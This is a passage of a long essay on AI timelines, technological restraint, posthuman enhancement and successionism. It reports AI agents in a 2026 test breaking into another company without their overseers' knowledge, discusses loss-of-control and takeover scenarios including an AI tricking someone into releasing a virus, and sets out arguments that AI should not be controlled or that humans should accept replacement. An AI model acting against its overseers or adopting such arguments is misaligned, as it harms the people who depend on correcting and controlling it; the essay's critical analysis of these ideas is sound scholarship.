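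Whether a computer has passed the Turing test, as Kurzweil predicted, depends on the version of the test. In a 2025 study at the University of California, San Diego, judges had five minutes to chat with a person and with GPT-4.5, and they took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time. Kurzweil's public bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor requires two-hour interviews and runs until 2029.

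Vinge was right that superhuman intelligence would not appear before 2005, but whether it has appeared since is disputed. In the Cybernews survey, 22.3 per cent of researchers said artificial general intelligence existed, and 5.9 per cent said superintelligence did. Most would presumably say that machines surpass people at some intellectual work but not all of it. The runaway change that Vinge expected within days or months has not followed, and people still run governments and companies.

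AI Impacts' respondents also predicted when AI would reach particular milestones, and their dates have often been too late. In 2023 they expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals. In October 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical manuscripts written by one of its models. The company says some of the results could contain errors, but if even a few are correct and important enough for those journals, the forecast was almost two decades too late.

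### Faster AI and human survival

Other measurements also show rapid progress. The testing organisation METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Its estimate was three and a half minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. METR considers its present tests unreliable beyond 16 hours.

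Such results bear mainly on when capable AI will arrive. Leaving other causes aside, the chance that humanity ends by 2040 is

$$P(\text{capable AI by 2040})\times P(\text{end by 2040, given capable AI by 2040}).$$

If capable AI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving by a given date, and a 10 per cent chance of ending humanity if it does, the chance of both is 5 per cent. If a new measurement convinces us that capable AI will certainly arrive by then, the chance of both rises to 10 per cent, unless the second estimate changes too. It might, because early arrival leaves less time to prepare. But a test of how long a programming task an AI can complete doesn't measure whether it would harm people or whether they could stop it.

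Forecast dates for advanced AI are less certain than they look. Respondents to the latest AI Impacts survey gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2042 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. They gave the same chance to the automation of every occupation, which sounds like much the same thing, only by 2098. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that analysts also have to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and both steps require judgement.

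It is also uncertain what would happen after machines reached that level. The 25 leading researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about whether AI that improves AI would cause explosive growth. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of matching them at every task, and a 60 per cent chance within thirty years. Someone who accepts the dates can therefore still expect people to have decades to adjust.

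### Has anyone stopped a technology?

Land claimed that human institutions are too slow to stop the process. One clear case of people holding back a technology would refute the view that nobody can ever do so, but it would not show that anyone will hold back this one.

Human reproductive cloning is the clearest case of technological restraint. After researchers in Scotland cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, dozens of countries banned the cloning of people, and thirty years later nobody has produced a verified human clone. Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys, so technical difficulty is probably not the only reason. But restraint was easy here because few people want a clone, the attempts would kill or harm many embryos and infants, and no country would lose a war or a market if its rivals cloned people first.

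Heritable gene editing tempts people more because it might prevent disease. In 2015, scientists at an international summit in Washington declared it irresponsible to create edited babies until the technique was safe and society broadly agreed. This amounted to a voluntary moratorium, which lasted until November 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. No wave of imitators followed, although American start-ups have since raised money for research on editing embryos.

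One person broke the rule, and it mostly survived. That is tolerable for gene editing, since He Jiankui's experiment affected three children. But if a single uncontrolled AI could kill everyone, a rule would fail completely if one laboratory broke it.

Military rivalry makes restraint harder. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then secretly built the largest such programme in history, partly because its leaders suspected the Americans of cheating. The same problem applies to AI, and commercial rivalry adds to it. One advantage is that training the most capable systems takes huge data centres that are hard to hide, but a finished model is a file that anyone who obtains it can copy.

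The first well-known attempt to pause AI failed. In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. None of the leading laboratories announced such a pause.

### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI paused some of its AI training after a security breach. In July, during a test, about 700 of its agents broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, without the knowledge of the researchers running the test. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company stopped part of the training of its newest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. A week after that date, it began releasing a new model, GPT-6 Astra.

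On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, an agreement among the companies on the pace of development, and cooperation between countries. He committed Anthropic to accepting independent evaluators whatever its rivals did, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Later that month, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models after more trouble with its agents. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved a release planned for October.

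Resistance to slowing AI development came quickly. The Associated Press reported that President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. He and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside audits on 29 September, but it is voluntary. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry had no need to slow down, although his company had just delayed a model over safety concerns. NDTV names the race between America and China as the main obstacle.

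The public seems more willing than researchers to restrain AI. NDTV cites a poll in which 83 per cent of Americans wanted to regulate or slow its development. In AI Impacts' latest survey of researchers, 34 per cent preferred faster progress over the next five years and 34 per cent preferred slower. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced work. The two surveys asked different questions, so their results don't necessarily show a change of opinion.

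These events refute the strongest form of Land's claim. People at the centre of the process noticed a danger and halted some of the most valuable projects in the world. But the first pause was brief, the company that imposed it also decided when to end it, and nobody had to stop competing. Amodei's only unilateral promise was about evaluators, and he left the pace to an agreement that does not yet exist. So far, the evidence supports the view that companies can stop for a few weeks, but it is still unclear whether governments could make all of them stop for years.

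A pause in AI development might have to last only years, because it can end once engineers know how to keep the systems under control. If they never find out, it would have to be permanent. A ban on cloning, by contrast, has to last for as long as people object to cloning.

The forecasts also depend on how likely regulation or a slowdown is. Williams's 70 per cent estimate is for a world with neither. Someone who accepted that figure, thought a slowdown would cut the risk to 10 per cent, and considered a slowdown as likely as not would put the overall risk at 40 per cent. Two forecasters who agree on every technical question could still give very different estimates if one has more confidence that politicians will act.

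### Which kind of ending is probable?

Partial displacement is the most probable ending, and it has begun in small ways. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, control comes in degrees, and people can lose some of it to systems far below superintelligence. If a company lets software agents choose its suppliers and negotiate its contracts, its staff may lose the ability to do that work. If agents keep improving and competition works as described earlier, people will hand over many more decisions in the same way.

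Complete displacement, in which people could no longer overrule the machines even if they tried, is a serious possibility, but the evidence doesn't make it probable. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". His warning is about displacement, though the headline mentions extinction. The attack on Hugging Face partly supports him, because it shows that agents can act together against their developers' wishes. But OpenAI then contained the agents, which would not be possible after an irreversible loss of control.

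Extinction also requires a physical means of killing everyone. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project imagines a much smarter AI tricking someone into making and releasing a virus. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, replies that a design is not enough, because the ingredients must be combined in the right order and at the right temperature, and most attempts would fail. His objection is strong against present systems but weaker against a machine that could run thousands of experiments and learn from each failure. The forecasters disagree about whether such a machine will exist and whether it would try to kill everyone. Both panels in the 2022 tournament thought extinction by AI this century improbable, and only a few individuals think it more likely than not.

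Transformation remains speculative, at least for the near future, and none of these surveys asked about it. He Jiankui changed a single gene, nobody can upload a mind, and even if a method of enhancing embryos worked, it would take a generation to produce adults. A superintelligent AI might speed all this up, but that forecast depends on the AI arriving first and on people still being able to choose what to do with it.

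The conceptual reading doesn't depend on any of these numbers.

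## Would it be good for people to become posthuman, and could we tell in advance?

Many transhumanists hope to become posthuman themselves. Whether that would be good for them is separate from how likely it is. Nick Bostrom thinks becoming posthuman could be very good for most people now alive. Nicholas Agar thinks it would be a mistake for nearly all of them, even if posthumans enjoyed their lives. Francis Fukuyama and Jürgen Habermas worry about its effect on equality, and David Roden argues that nobody can judge posthuman lives until some exist.

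### Health, thought and feeling

Bostrom considers only whether becoming posthuman would be good for the person who does it, leaving aside whether it is possible, what it would cost and what it would do to society. He imagines the change in stages. At first your knee stops hurting, difficult arguments get easier to follow, and you hear patterns in music that you used to miss. You watch less television and take up the saxophone. By the age of 170 you are inventing new forms of art, and you and your friends speak a language that descends from English and expresses thoughts no present human could have.

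He starts with health because most people already act as if they want more of it: they buy cars with airbags and expect extra pay for dangerous work. Economists have estimated from such choices that American workers value a statistical life at about $7 million, which means they want about $700 to take on an extra one-in-ten-thousand chance of death.

Survey evidence on whether people want longer lives is mixed. In one survey that Bostrom cites, only 27 per cent wanted to live to 100 or beyond, yet 64 per cent said that reaching 100 would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and no alcohol or cigarettes. He suspects that people asked how long they would ideally live try to show that they have come to terms with death. Very old people, who should know best, mostly want to go on living. Among 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, about 41 per cent would not give up any time alive in exchange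 for excellent health, and another 28 per cent would give up at most one month in twelve.

In *Human vs. Posthuman* (Hughes, Bostrom and Moreno, 2007), which includes an exchange of letters with Agar, Bostrom argues that avoiding cancer is still desirable after the age of seventy. He estimates that life expectancy would be about a thousand years if medicine eliminated lethal diseases and other causes of death stayed the same. The risk of death would then be one in a thousand each year, so about 90 per cent of people would survive any given century.

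Such long lives might have drawbacks. In *Destiny and Desire*, Blackford (2021) responds to Bernard Williams's argument that an immortal would eventually be unbearably bored by pointing out that hunger and sexual desire return however often we satisfy them. Agar instead predicts, as does the life-extension researcher Aubrey de Grey, that people who didn't age would become extremely afraid of death. A car journey with a one-in-a-million chance of death shortens expected life by about 21 minutes for a person with forty years left, but by nearly nine hours for someone with a thousand years left. Extra caution would therefore make sense, though such people would also have more reason to build safer roads. Blackford considers the prediction speculative, and nobody has lived long enough to test it.

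Bostrom's evidence on cognition is weaker. He has the impression that gifted musicians are at least as keen to improve as people with no ear for music, and he guesses that this would be true even if they were alone in a cell for life with only their instruments. He argues that if getting better remains worthwhile up to the top of the human range, it would be odd if it stopped being worthwhile just there. But the keenness may have produced the skill, as he admits in a footnote. The best level could also lie only slightly beyond the human range. Being taller helps a basketball player throughout the range of human height, but a player four metres tall would have heart trouble.

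Emotion is harder still, because people disagree about what would count as an improvement. Bostrom compares us to children who can't understand why adults care so much about romantic love. He also describes a tribe that has always lived in one narrow valley. A sage climbs the mountain, sees plains, forests and a sea, and tells the others that there must be great riches out there. Similarly, far more kinds of life are possible for posthumans than for humans, so it would be surprising if all the best ones were human.

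This is a good argument for Bostrom's claim that some posthuman lives would be very good. But others would be bad, and people need to know in advance which changes lead to the good ones. Bostrom assumes a society well adapted to its posthuman members and says he isn't predicting one.

### Valuing what nobody has experienced

Bostrom borrows a theory of value from the American philosopher David Lewis to explain how something could be good for us even if we can't yet appreciate it. In Bostrom's version, something is valuable for a person if and only if she would value it if she were perfectly rational, perfectly well-informed and perfectly acquainted with it. For example, someone who has never heard music might love it if she heard it. Bostrom doesn't claim to have proved that we would value posthuman lives under these conditions, since even the people best placed to judge today are neither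 perfectly rational nor perfectly informed.

Agar replied in 2007 that Bostrom had misread Lewis. He said Lewis wanted to describe the values people have now, not those they might acquire after a lobotomy, years of heroin or radical enhancement. Agar's example is a drunk who says she wants to drive home. If she fully imagined the drive, including her slow reactions, she would realise that she doesn't want to. Agar argues that what posthumans enjoy is irrelevant to the musical values of humans, just as it is irrelevant to the drunk's values that a perfectly rational being might drive faultlessly when drunk.

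The two disagree about how much we can change the person who is judging. A person can become acquainted with another ten years of good health just by imagining more of what she already has, but she may need a posthuman brain to become acquainted with posthuman music. After that change, we can no longer infer from her approval what she valued before. So the theory supports Bostrom's case for health well, but his case for new arts and emotions much less. In the letters he mostly argues from health.

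### Would the same person still be there?

Becoming posthuman can be good for you only if you survive the change. Bostrom imagines an ordinary man called Joe Bloggs who could turn into the composer Joseph Haydn. Haydn may have had the better life, but Bloggs would have to lose his memories, aims and personality to become him, and would then arguably no longer exist. Someone who becomes posthuman could keep all those things. Bostrom thinks survival is clearest if the changes add to a person's capacities without taking any away, happen gradually, and are her own free choice at every step. It also helps if she keeps using her old abilities, keeps her memories, many of her basic desires and many of her friends, and can fit the change into her life story.

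In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the English philosopher Derek Parfit gave a way to describe how much of a person carries over from one stage of life to another. Two stages are connected if they have direct psychological links, such as a memory of an experience or an intention the person later carries out. They are strongly connected if they have at least half as many links as nearly everyone keeps from one day to the next. Two stages are continuous if a chain of strongly connected stages joins them, even if they have few direct links to each other.

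Take a teacher of forty who has one treatment a year for a century. Each treatment replaces 3 per cent of whatever remains of her original memories, intentions and traits, so after $n$ treatments the share still in place is

$$0.97^n.$$

After 22 treatments 51 per cent is left, and after 23 just under 50 per cent is left. By the age of 63 the teacher is no longer strongly connected to the woman who began, although nothing special happened that year. After 100 treatments less than 5 per cent is left. Yet she is strongly connected to herself from one year to the next, so an unbroken chain of strong connections links her at forty to her at 140.

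Parfit would say that we already know everything that matters, whether or not we say the teacher has survived. He imagined surgeons moving the two halves of his brain into two bodies, so that two people woke up with his memories and character. They couldn't both be him, because they are two people. But if only one half had survived the operation, he would have counted that as survival, and it seems strange that he would die because the other half survived too. Parfit concluded that what matters is psychological connectedness and continuity, which come in degrees, rather than identity. He also thought that people could reasonably care less about parts of their future to which they are only weakly connected. On that view, the teacher at forty has some reason to care about how well life goes at 140, but less than she has to care about next year.

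Her losses come from replacement, which Bostrom's conditions mostly rule out. If the treatments only added to her mind and doubled its contents every ten years, everything from her first forty years would still be there after a century, but it would make up less than a thousandth of her mind. By Parfit's measure she would have lost no connections, though she might rarely think of the school where she used to teach.

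Bostrom's best argument compares becoming posthuman to growing up. An adult has few psychological links to the baby he once was. If so few links mean that the baby didn't survive, then failing to survive in this sense isn't bad, because nobody thinks growing up is a misfortune for a baby. If the baby did survive, then a person who became posthuman through changes no greater than these would survive too. The philosopher Walter Glannon argued that lives of 200 years or more would be undesirable because psychological links can't stretch that far, and Bostrom gives him the same answer.

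Comparing becoming posthuman to growing up leaves out what people have to lose. A person of forty may have a marriage, a career and favourite novels, none of which a baby has. In his 2014 *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, Agar also argues that children should respect the judgement of their adult selves because most children want and expect to grow up. An adult who doesn't plan to become posthuman needn't defer to a possible posthuman who would think her love for her husband worthless.

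### Values that belong to a species

Agar's own case against becoming posthuman is the subject of his book *Humanity's End* (2010). He opposes only radical enhancement, which he describes in *Thoughts about our species' future* (2010) as raising human abilities to levels that "greatly exceed what is currently possible for human beings". He accepts moderate enhancement, such as genetic changes that make someone as good an athlete as today's champions. John Danaher's blog sets out the argument in Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011), in roughly these steps:

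1. People should do what promotes or honours their values, and avoid what might not.
2. Some experiences and ways of living that members of one species rightly value may have no value for members of another.
3. Radical enhancement may create beings who don't belong to the human species.
4. So it may create beings whose experiences and ways of living have no value for humans.
5. So people should not pursue it.

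Agar defines a species as a population whose members can breed with each other but not with outsiders, and he thinks radical enhancement would probably create barriers to breeding. Blackford doubts this. He thinks the barriers would be mainly psychological, and perhaps no greater than those that already exist between people from different cultures or classes. People who didn't age might marry among themselves, as rich people in Hollywood often do, without becoming a new species.

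Most of Agar's argument still holds without an appeal to the species, because his examples concern what a particular person would lose. Much of what we care about most depends on having roughly human abilities. People read Jane Austen for what she tells them about human beings, and a mind far beyond ours might find her characters as dull as we find the social life of chimpanzees. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Agar also considers a chess player whose brain chip lets him compete with the computer Deep Blue on equal terms. The player would miss Garry Kasparov's experience of developing his talent over many years. The reviewer suggests that there would still be room for ingenuity, unless the chip contained every possible game.

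Agar points out in his letter to Danaher that gradual change doesn't answer this objection. Sudden dementia is more frightening than slow dementia, but people have good reason to prevent both. Agar thinks his own values make it wrong for him to become a chimpanzee, even though there is nothing objectively inferior about being one. Likewise, he can object to becoming posthuman without claiming that posthuman lives are bad.

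Transhumanists reply that human values don't have to include staying human. Blackford notes that the philosopher Niko Kolodny asks why we shouldn't "chafe at being confined to the merely human". If people already value understanding, health and the power to act, their present values may favour radical enhancement. The sociologist James Hughes wrote in 2007 that most transhumanists would be content if everyone found their own values, human or not, so long as nobody stopped others from changing.

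Bostrom has already conceded something very close to Agar's conclusion. In his example, Mr Bloggs is so devoted to Mrs Bloggs that he would never go against her deepest wishes, and she doesn't want him to become posthuman. Bostrom accepts that becoming posthuman might then be bad for Mr Bloggs. He regards this as a special case, while Agar, in his letter, calls radical enhancement "prudentially irrational for the vast majority of us". So they disagree largely about how many people resemble Mr Bloggs, and neither philosopher has tried to answer that question with evidence. Davies, in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, discusses Agar's view as a form of evaluative conservatism, the view that we should have some preference for the values in our present way of living.

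### Human nature and equal rights

Fukuyama's objection in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) is political. He argued that equal rights depend on a nature that all human beings share. He gave the name Factor X to the essential quality that remains when we ignore everything accidental about a person, such as skin colour, class and talent. In his view, it comes from reason, moral choice, language and emotion working together in a whole human being, rather than from any single ability. He feared that if biotechnology altered that whole, we would lose the reason for treating everyone as equals, and people who could afford the alterations might claim greater rights than those who couldn't.

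Some transhumanists reply that being natural doesn't make a thing good. Cruelty and tribal hatred seem to be natural too, and Bostrom writes that human nature contains too much that is "thoroughly unrespectable" for it to settle what is good. The philosopher Allen Buchanan, whom Blackford quotes, adds that if we can judge some parts of our nature good and others bad, our standard must be partly independent of that nature. Fukuyama could answer that the good and bad parts are hard to separate, since the capacity for anger that makes people violent also makes them resist injustice. That is a reason to be careful about which parts we change, but it doesn't show that we should change none.

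*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) responds to the objection about equality by arguing for a concept of dignity wide enough to cover many possible posthumans as well as humans. John Rawls compared this kind of equality to the points inside a circle, which are all equally inside it however near they are to the centre. Einstein was cleverer than his neighbours but had no more rights than they did, and a posthuman could likewise be cleverer than Einstein without having more rights than a human.

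This answers people who doubt that posthumans would deserve equal rights, but it is less useful to those who fear that posthumans wouldn't grant equal rights to humans. Agar and Hughes both want everyone to have equal moral status, but Agar compares relying on it to leaving a pile of money on a street corner with your name on it. The label ought to protect the money, but people use banks because it might not. Bronstein (2010), in *Book review*, describes one of Agar's darker scenarios, in which people with centuries to live have good reason to test medical treatments on those with only decades. She adds that the world's poor would have no choice about being left behind, because many of them can't get treatment for malaria now. Hughes proposes widening access, as governments did with literacy. Whether they would do so again depends on politics, which Bostrom's case for becoming posthuman deliberately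 leaves out.

### Changes that parents choose

In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that a child whose genes other people had designed might be unable to see herself as the sole author of her own life. A daughter whose parents push her towards the violin can argue with them, refuse to practise and later reject what they wanted, but she has no such way to resist a gene they chose before she was born. Habermas thought this would create a new inequality between generations, because one person would have fixed another's starting point and the other could never do the same in return. He made an exception for preventing serious diseases, since we can safely presume that the child would agree.

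Habermas objects to another person's intentions shaping a child's genes, so pointing out that no child chooses her genes doesn't answer him. A better reply is that upbringing can't always be undone either. A child who grows up without hearing any language never fully recovers, and parents who take their daughter to church every week shape her before she can object. Agar's earlier book, *Liberal Eugenics*, defended enhancements that enrich a child's possible life plans and opposed those that constrain them. By that standard, parents could give a child a stronger memory, which would help a violinist, an engineer or a rebel, but not a built-in passion for the violin, which would mainly serve the parents.

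That reply works for small improvements. Turning a child into a posthuman is different, because the change might cut her off from every human way of life, including her parents'. She also could not have chosen each step freely, which Bostrom's conditions for survival require. The objection is weak when adults alter only themselves. It is also weaker if later technology lets children reverse what their parents did, though the change might cause a child's wish to keep or reverse it.

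### Roden's Wide Human

Roden rejects the assumption, shared by everyone discussed so far, that we know roughly what posthumans would be like. He defines them without listing any abilities, and begins with the way technology has already shaped us. Genes that let adults digest milk spread after people began to keep dairy herds. Nobody does long division by instinct, and we depend on writing, number systems and other people's knowledge for most of what we think of as human achievement. Roden calls the whole network of people, languages, laws, cities and machines the Wide Human. A thing belongs to the network as long as it depends on the network to keep working and contributes something in return. Cows, mobile phones and toothbrushes are therefore "wide humans", although only members of *Homo sapiens* are also human in the narrow sense.

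Anything that a technical process produces from a part of this network is its wide descendant, and so is anything that a technical process produces from such a descendant. According to what Roden calls the disconnection thesis, a wide descendant is posthuman if and only if it meets one of two conditions:

- it has stopped belonging to the Wide Human because of some technical alteration;
- it is a wide descendant of a being that has done so.

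By this definition, a woman who stayed healthy until 170 and still bought her bread at the local shop would not be posthuman. Roden's own example is a group of people who link their brains so that they can think together without words. Eventually they stop needing language and lose the ability to hold beliefs that a sentence could express. They might then be unable to take part in our society, just as we couldn't take part in theirs. If they could also maintain themselves and have descendants without our help, they would be posthuman. It is unclear whether the change would have improved them, because they would have gained one great ability and lost another.

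Unlike Agar's definition, this one doesn't depend on breeding, so it still works for uploads and for children with artificial genes. It doesn't require a human essence either. But it may include too much. If engineers gave a grass new genes that let it spread beyond the fields without farmers, it would seem to meet the first condition, though few people have such a plant in mind when they worry about humanity becoming posthuman. Roden says more about agency in his later book, *Posthuman Life*. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he describes agents there as functionally autonomous systems, which need not have anything like a human psychology. The reviewer objects that being an agent doesn't make something a moral agent, because morality also involves motives and emotions.

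### The posthuman impasse

Roden argues that if what we do now could lead to posthumans, we have a duty to work out whether that would be good or bad, which he calls accounting. But posthumans might differ from us so much that we couldn't tell whether their lives were worth living. The alternative is discounting, which means considering only the effects of technology on humans and slightly improved humans. That would be irresponsible, given how much is at stake. Roden calls this problem the posthuman impasse, because we ought to evaluate posthumans but may be unable to.

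He thinks we can't because disconnection would be diachronically emergent, meaning that it would develop over time and nobody could work it out from the starting conditions without letting the process run. In the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, for example, cells on a grid live or die by a few simple rules. One starting pattern has only five live cells, yet it keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it settles down, and people found that out by running it.

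Roden doesn't think posthumans would be incomprehensible forever. Since he rejects essences, he sees no reason to believe that some minds are permanently beyond human understanding. There might also be people in between, able to think both with and without language, who could interpret between humans and posthumans. Once a disconnection had happened, we could study it and predict similar ones.

He concludes from this that if we have an interest in evaluating posthumans, and could do so only if they emerged, then we have an interest in making posthumans or becoming posthuman ourselves.

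The need to evaluate posthumans doesn't by itself give us a reason to create them, because we need to evaluate them in order to decide whether to create them. If you ought to read a contract before signing it, but the other side will show it to you only after you sign, that doesn't give you a reason to sign. Roden's argument is better if posthumans may appear whatever we intend, because we would then have a practical interest in understanding them early, and perhaps in having some of our own people among them.

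### What does precaution forbid?

The usual objection to risky experiments is the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to do something that may cause great harm. Roden admits that his proposal looks bad by this principle. Nobody can show that posthumans will be harmless if it is impossible to know beforehand what they will be like.

But the principle has many versions. Philosophical Disquisitions cites Neil Manson's analysis, in which each version must specify the harm, how much evidence is required and what people should then do.

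| Version | Harm | Evidence required | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest | Any serious harm | None beyond some uncertainty | Don't develop the technology |
| Agar's | The loss of what humans value, or danger to unenhanced people | A possibility | No radical enhancement until its defenders show that good outcomes are very probable |
| Roden's | A disconnection that goes badly | Reasonable, though it need not be conclusive | Mark the activity as suspect and take care |

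Roden argues that the strictest version defeats itself. Almost every decision about technology, including a decision to give one up, has uncertain long-term effects, so the strictest version would forbid nearly everything. His own version avoids this, but he thinks it can't yet forbid anything in particular. No forecaster in the nineteenth century could have foreseen that George Boole's and Gottlob Frege's work on formal logic would help make computer programming possible, and we are no better at spotting which of today's research leads to posthumans. He concludes that we must put ourselves in a position to see the evidence, which will arrive only when a disconnection is close.

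The reviewer of *Posthuman Life* makes the related point that precaution assumes we control the process. We might not notice that we were becoming posthuman until it had already happened.

Roden's reply succeeds against a ban on all research that might one day matter, but it doesn't justify going further once the evidence is in. By his own account, there would be a time when the technology existed and its potential for disconnection was visible. Under a moderate precautionary principle, we should then pause and examine the technology, and Roden needs another argument to justify continuing. Agar's version has a different weakness, because it accounts only for the dangers of acting. It is also a serious harm if people keep dying of old age while the defenders of radical enhancement look for proof.

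### An experiment that nobody can end

We often learn by trying things, and this is usually reasonable because we can stop. Let $q$ be the chance that posthuman lives turn out well, $G$ the gain if they do, $B$ the harm if they don't, and $c$ the smaller cost of a failed trial that people can undo. The expected value of trying is then

$$qG-(1-q)c \quad\text{if people can undo it,}\qquad qG-(1-q)B \quad\text{if they can't.}$$

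With $q=0.5$, $G=100$, $B=300$ and $c=5$, the reversible trial is worth 47.5 and the irreversible one is worth $-100$. People learn the same thing from both, but in the irreversible trial they learn it too late to use it.

Roden's definition makes disconnection hard to reverse. Posthumans in his sense can survive and reproduce without the human network, so we couldn't end the experiment by withdrawing our support. We might be able to destroy them, but if their lives were worth living, that would be mass killing. Perhaps they could choose to rejoin us.

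It is also unclear who would judge the results. Blackford draws on the philosopher L. A. Paul's idea of a transformative experience, which teaches you something you can't learn in any other way and also changes the values by which you judge it. New parents, for example, are often glad they had children, but they are judging that decision with a parent's values. Posthumans might similarly approve of having become posthuman, and engineers could even have designed them to approve. Humans who stayed as they were might disapprove only because they couldn't understand what the others had gained. Roden's interpreters, who would be familiar with both human and posthuman life, would be better judges than either group, if such people are possible.

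Blackford doesn't think this should stop us altogether, because people make transformative choices all the time. A student who wants to be a doctor can watch doctors at work and ask them what it's like. But nobody can do this with radical enhancement, which he compares to setting off on a high-risk adventure. He therefore recommends reaching radical enhancement through moderate enhancement, with pauses to assess the results and decide whether to continue.

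This is sensible advice for health. People who gained ten years of good health from a treatment could tell us how they found it, and they could stop if they hated it. But small steps can also hide a large change. Our teacher might approve of every treatment because she would judge each one by the values the last had left her with, and she could end up in a state that would have horrified her at forty. When taking stock, we would also have to include the views of people who had not had the treatments.

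Small steps also teach us less about changes of a different kind. A few healthy 120-year-olds would teach us a good deal about living to 150 but almost nothing about living without language.

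## Should humans accept being replaced by successors?

A person who becomes posthuman might live to enjoy it, but people replaced by artificial successors would not. Some computer scientists and philosophers still hold that humanity should accept replacement, or even arrange it, a view called successionism. Its defenders argue from parenthood, equality, welfare and the importance of consciousness. These are reasons to treat artificial minds well if they can feel anything, but most of them don't show that humans should disappear to make room. The argument from welfare comes closest, though it often supports keeping humans as well.

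### Successors as children

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the classic version of the argument from parenthood in *Mind Children* (1988). He called intelligent machines "the children of our minds", a phrase that Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes with some alarm. Moravec expected people to live off the machines' work for a time and then fade away like aged parents. He thought little would be lost, because the machines could remember almost everything about us. Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes Moravec as saying that he isn't as alarmed as many because he sees these machines as "ourselves in more potent form".

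Richard Sutton, who in March 2025 received the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, uses the same comparison to argue against controlling AI. In a *Wall Street Journal* essay, which Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes at length, he asks whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. He had earlier said that "we should not resist succession". *Can Humanity Survive AI* quotes him as saying that our understanding and our consciousness "can go on without meat humans".

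The comparison between successors and children is partly right, since good parents don't insist that their children stay like them, and many are proud when their children surpass them. Danaher argues that creating artificial offspring could make our own lives more meaningful, partly because it matters to us that lives like ours continue after we die. But this would be equally true if humanity had both human and artificial descendants.

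Even if successors are seen as humanity's children, children usually inherit when their parents die, not by forcing them out of their house while they are alive. Parents can't switch off a son, but the police can stop him if he attacks the neighbours, and his greater intelligence would be no defence. Humanity also already has human children, whose claim to inherit the world is at least as good as that of any other successor.

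Parents can also trust a child partly because they know roughly what she will be like. She has the same kind of brain as they do, so she will feel pain and probably love somebody. Engineers would have to give a machine these capacities on purpose or hope they arose in training.

### The charge of speciesism

At Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, Google's co-founder Larry Page argued that digital life was the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* cites the physicist Max Tegmark's recollection of the conversation in his book *Life 3.0*. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, from If Anyone Builds It, quotes an account of the quarrel in which Page also expected many kinds of intelligence to compete for resources, with the best winning. Musk said the machines would destroy humanity, and Page called him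 a "specieist". According to *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, Page has also reportedly dismissed efforts to protect human consciousness from AI as "sentimental nonsense".

Page hasn't published a defence of his view, so we have to reconstruct it. One part is that a being's moral importance depends on its mind rather than its species or what it is made of. On this view, if a machine could suffer, its suffering would matter. The philosopher Peter Singer made a similar argument about animals in the 1970s, which made the word "speciesism" famous. He argued that a pig's pain matters as much as an equal pain in a human.

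This is a good argument for equal consideration, but it doesn't support replacement. Someone who believes that two ethnic groups matter equally has no reason to want one to replace the other. Equal consideration would protect humans and machines equally from each other.

Page also claims that the best minds would win a free competition. But competition rewards whatever helps a competitor win. Rats have wiped out many species of island birds, and few people think the islands are better for it. Among artificial minds, selection might even favour those that never enjoy anything, as Bostrom fears. Judging whether the winners were better would require a standard other than winning, which would make the competition unnecessary.

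Sutton said, more carefully, that it would be all right for AI to wipe us out if we were really "holding the universe back from being the best universe that it could". That condition requires an account of what makes one universe better than another. Landymore objects that successionists treat humans as expendable while giving them a special cosmic role as a stepping stone, and asks why the universe should require this of anyone. *Why I Am Not a Successionist* rejects the demand for impartiality altogether and compares preferring humans to preferring one's own family.

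### Shiller's argument from welfare

One standard for a better universe is that its inhabitants' lives go better. The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, used it in 2017 to argue that humanity should arrange its own extinction. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. We will be able to build minds with every morally relevant trait that natural minds have, including consciousness, love and creativity.
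2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody can satisfy.
3. We should make the lives of future generations much better whenever this costs us comparatively little, even if it changes who will exist.
4. Resources are limited, and artificial creatures would get more well-being out of them than humans do.
5. Humanity could die out in relative comfort, so the cost to us would be comparatively low.
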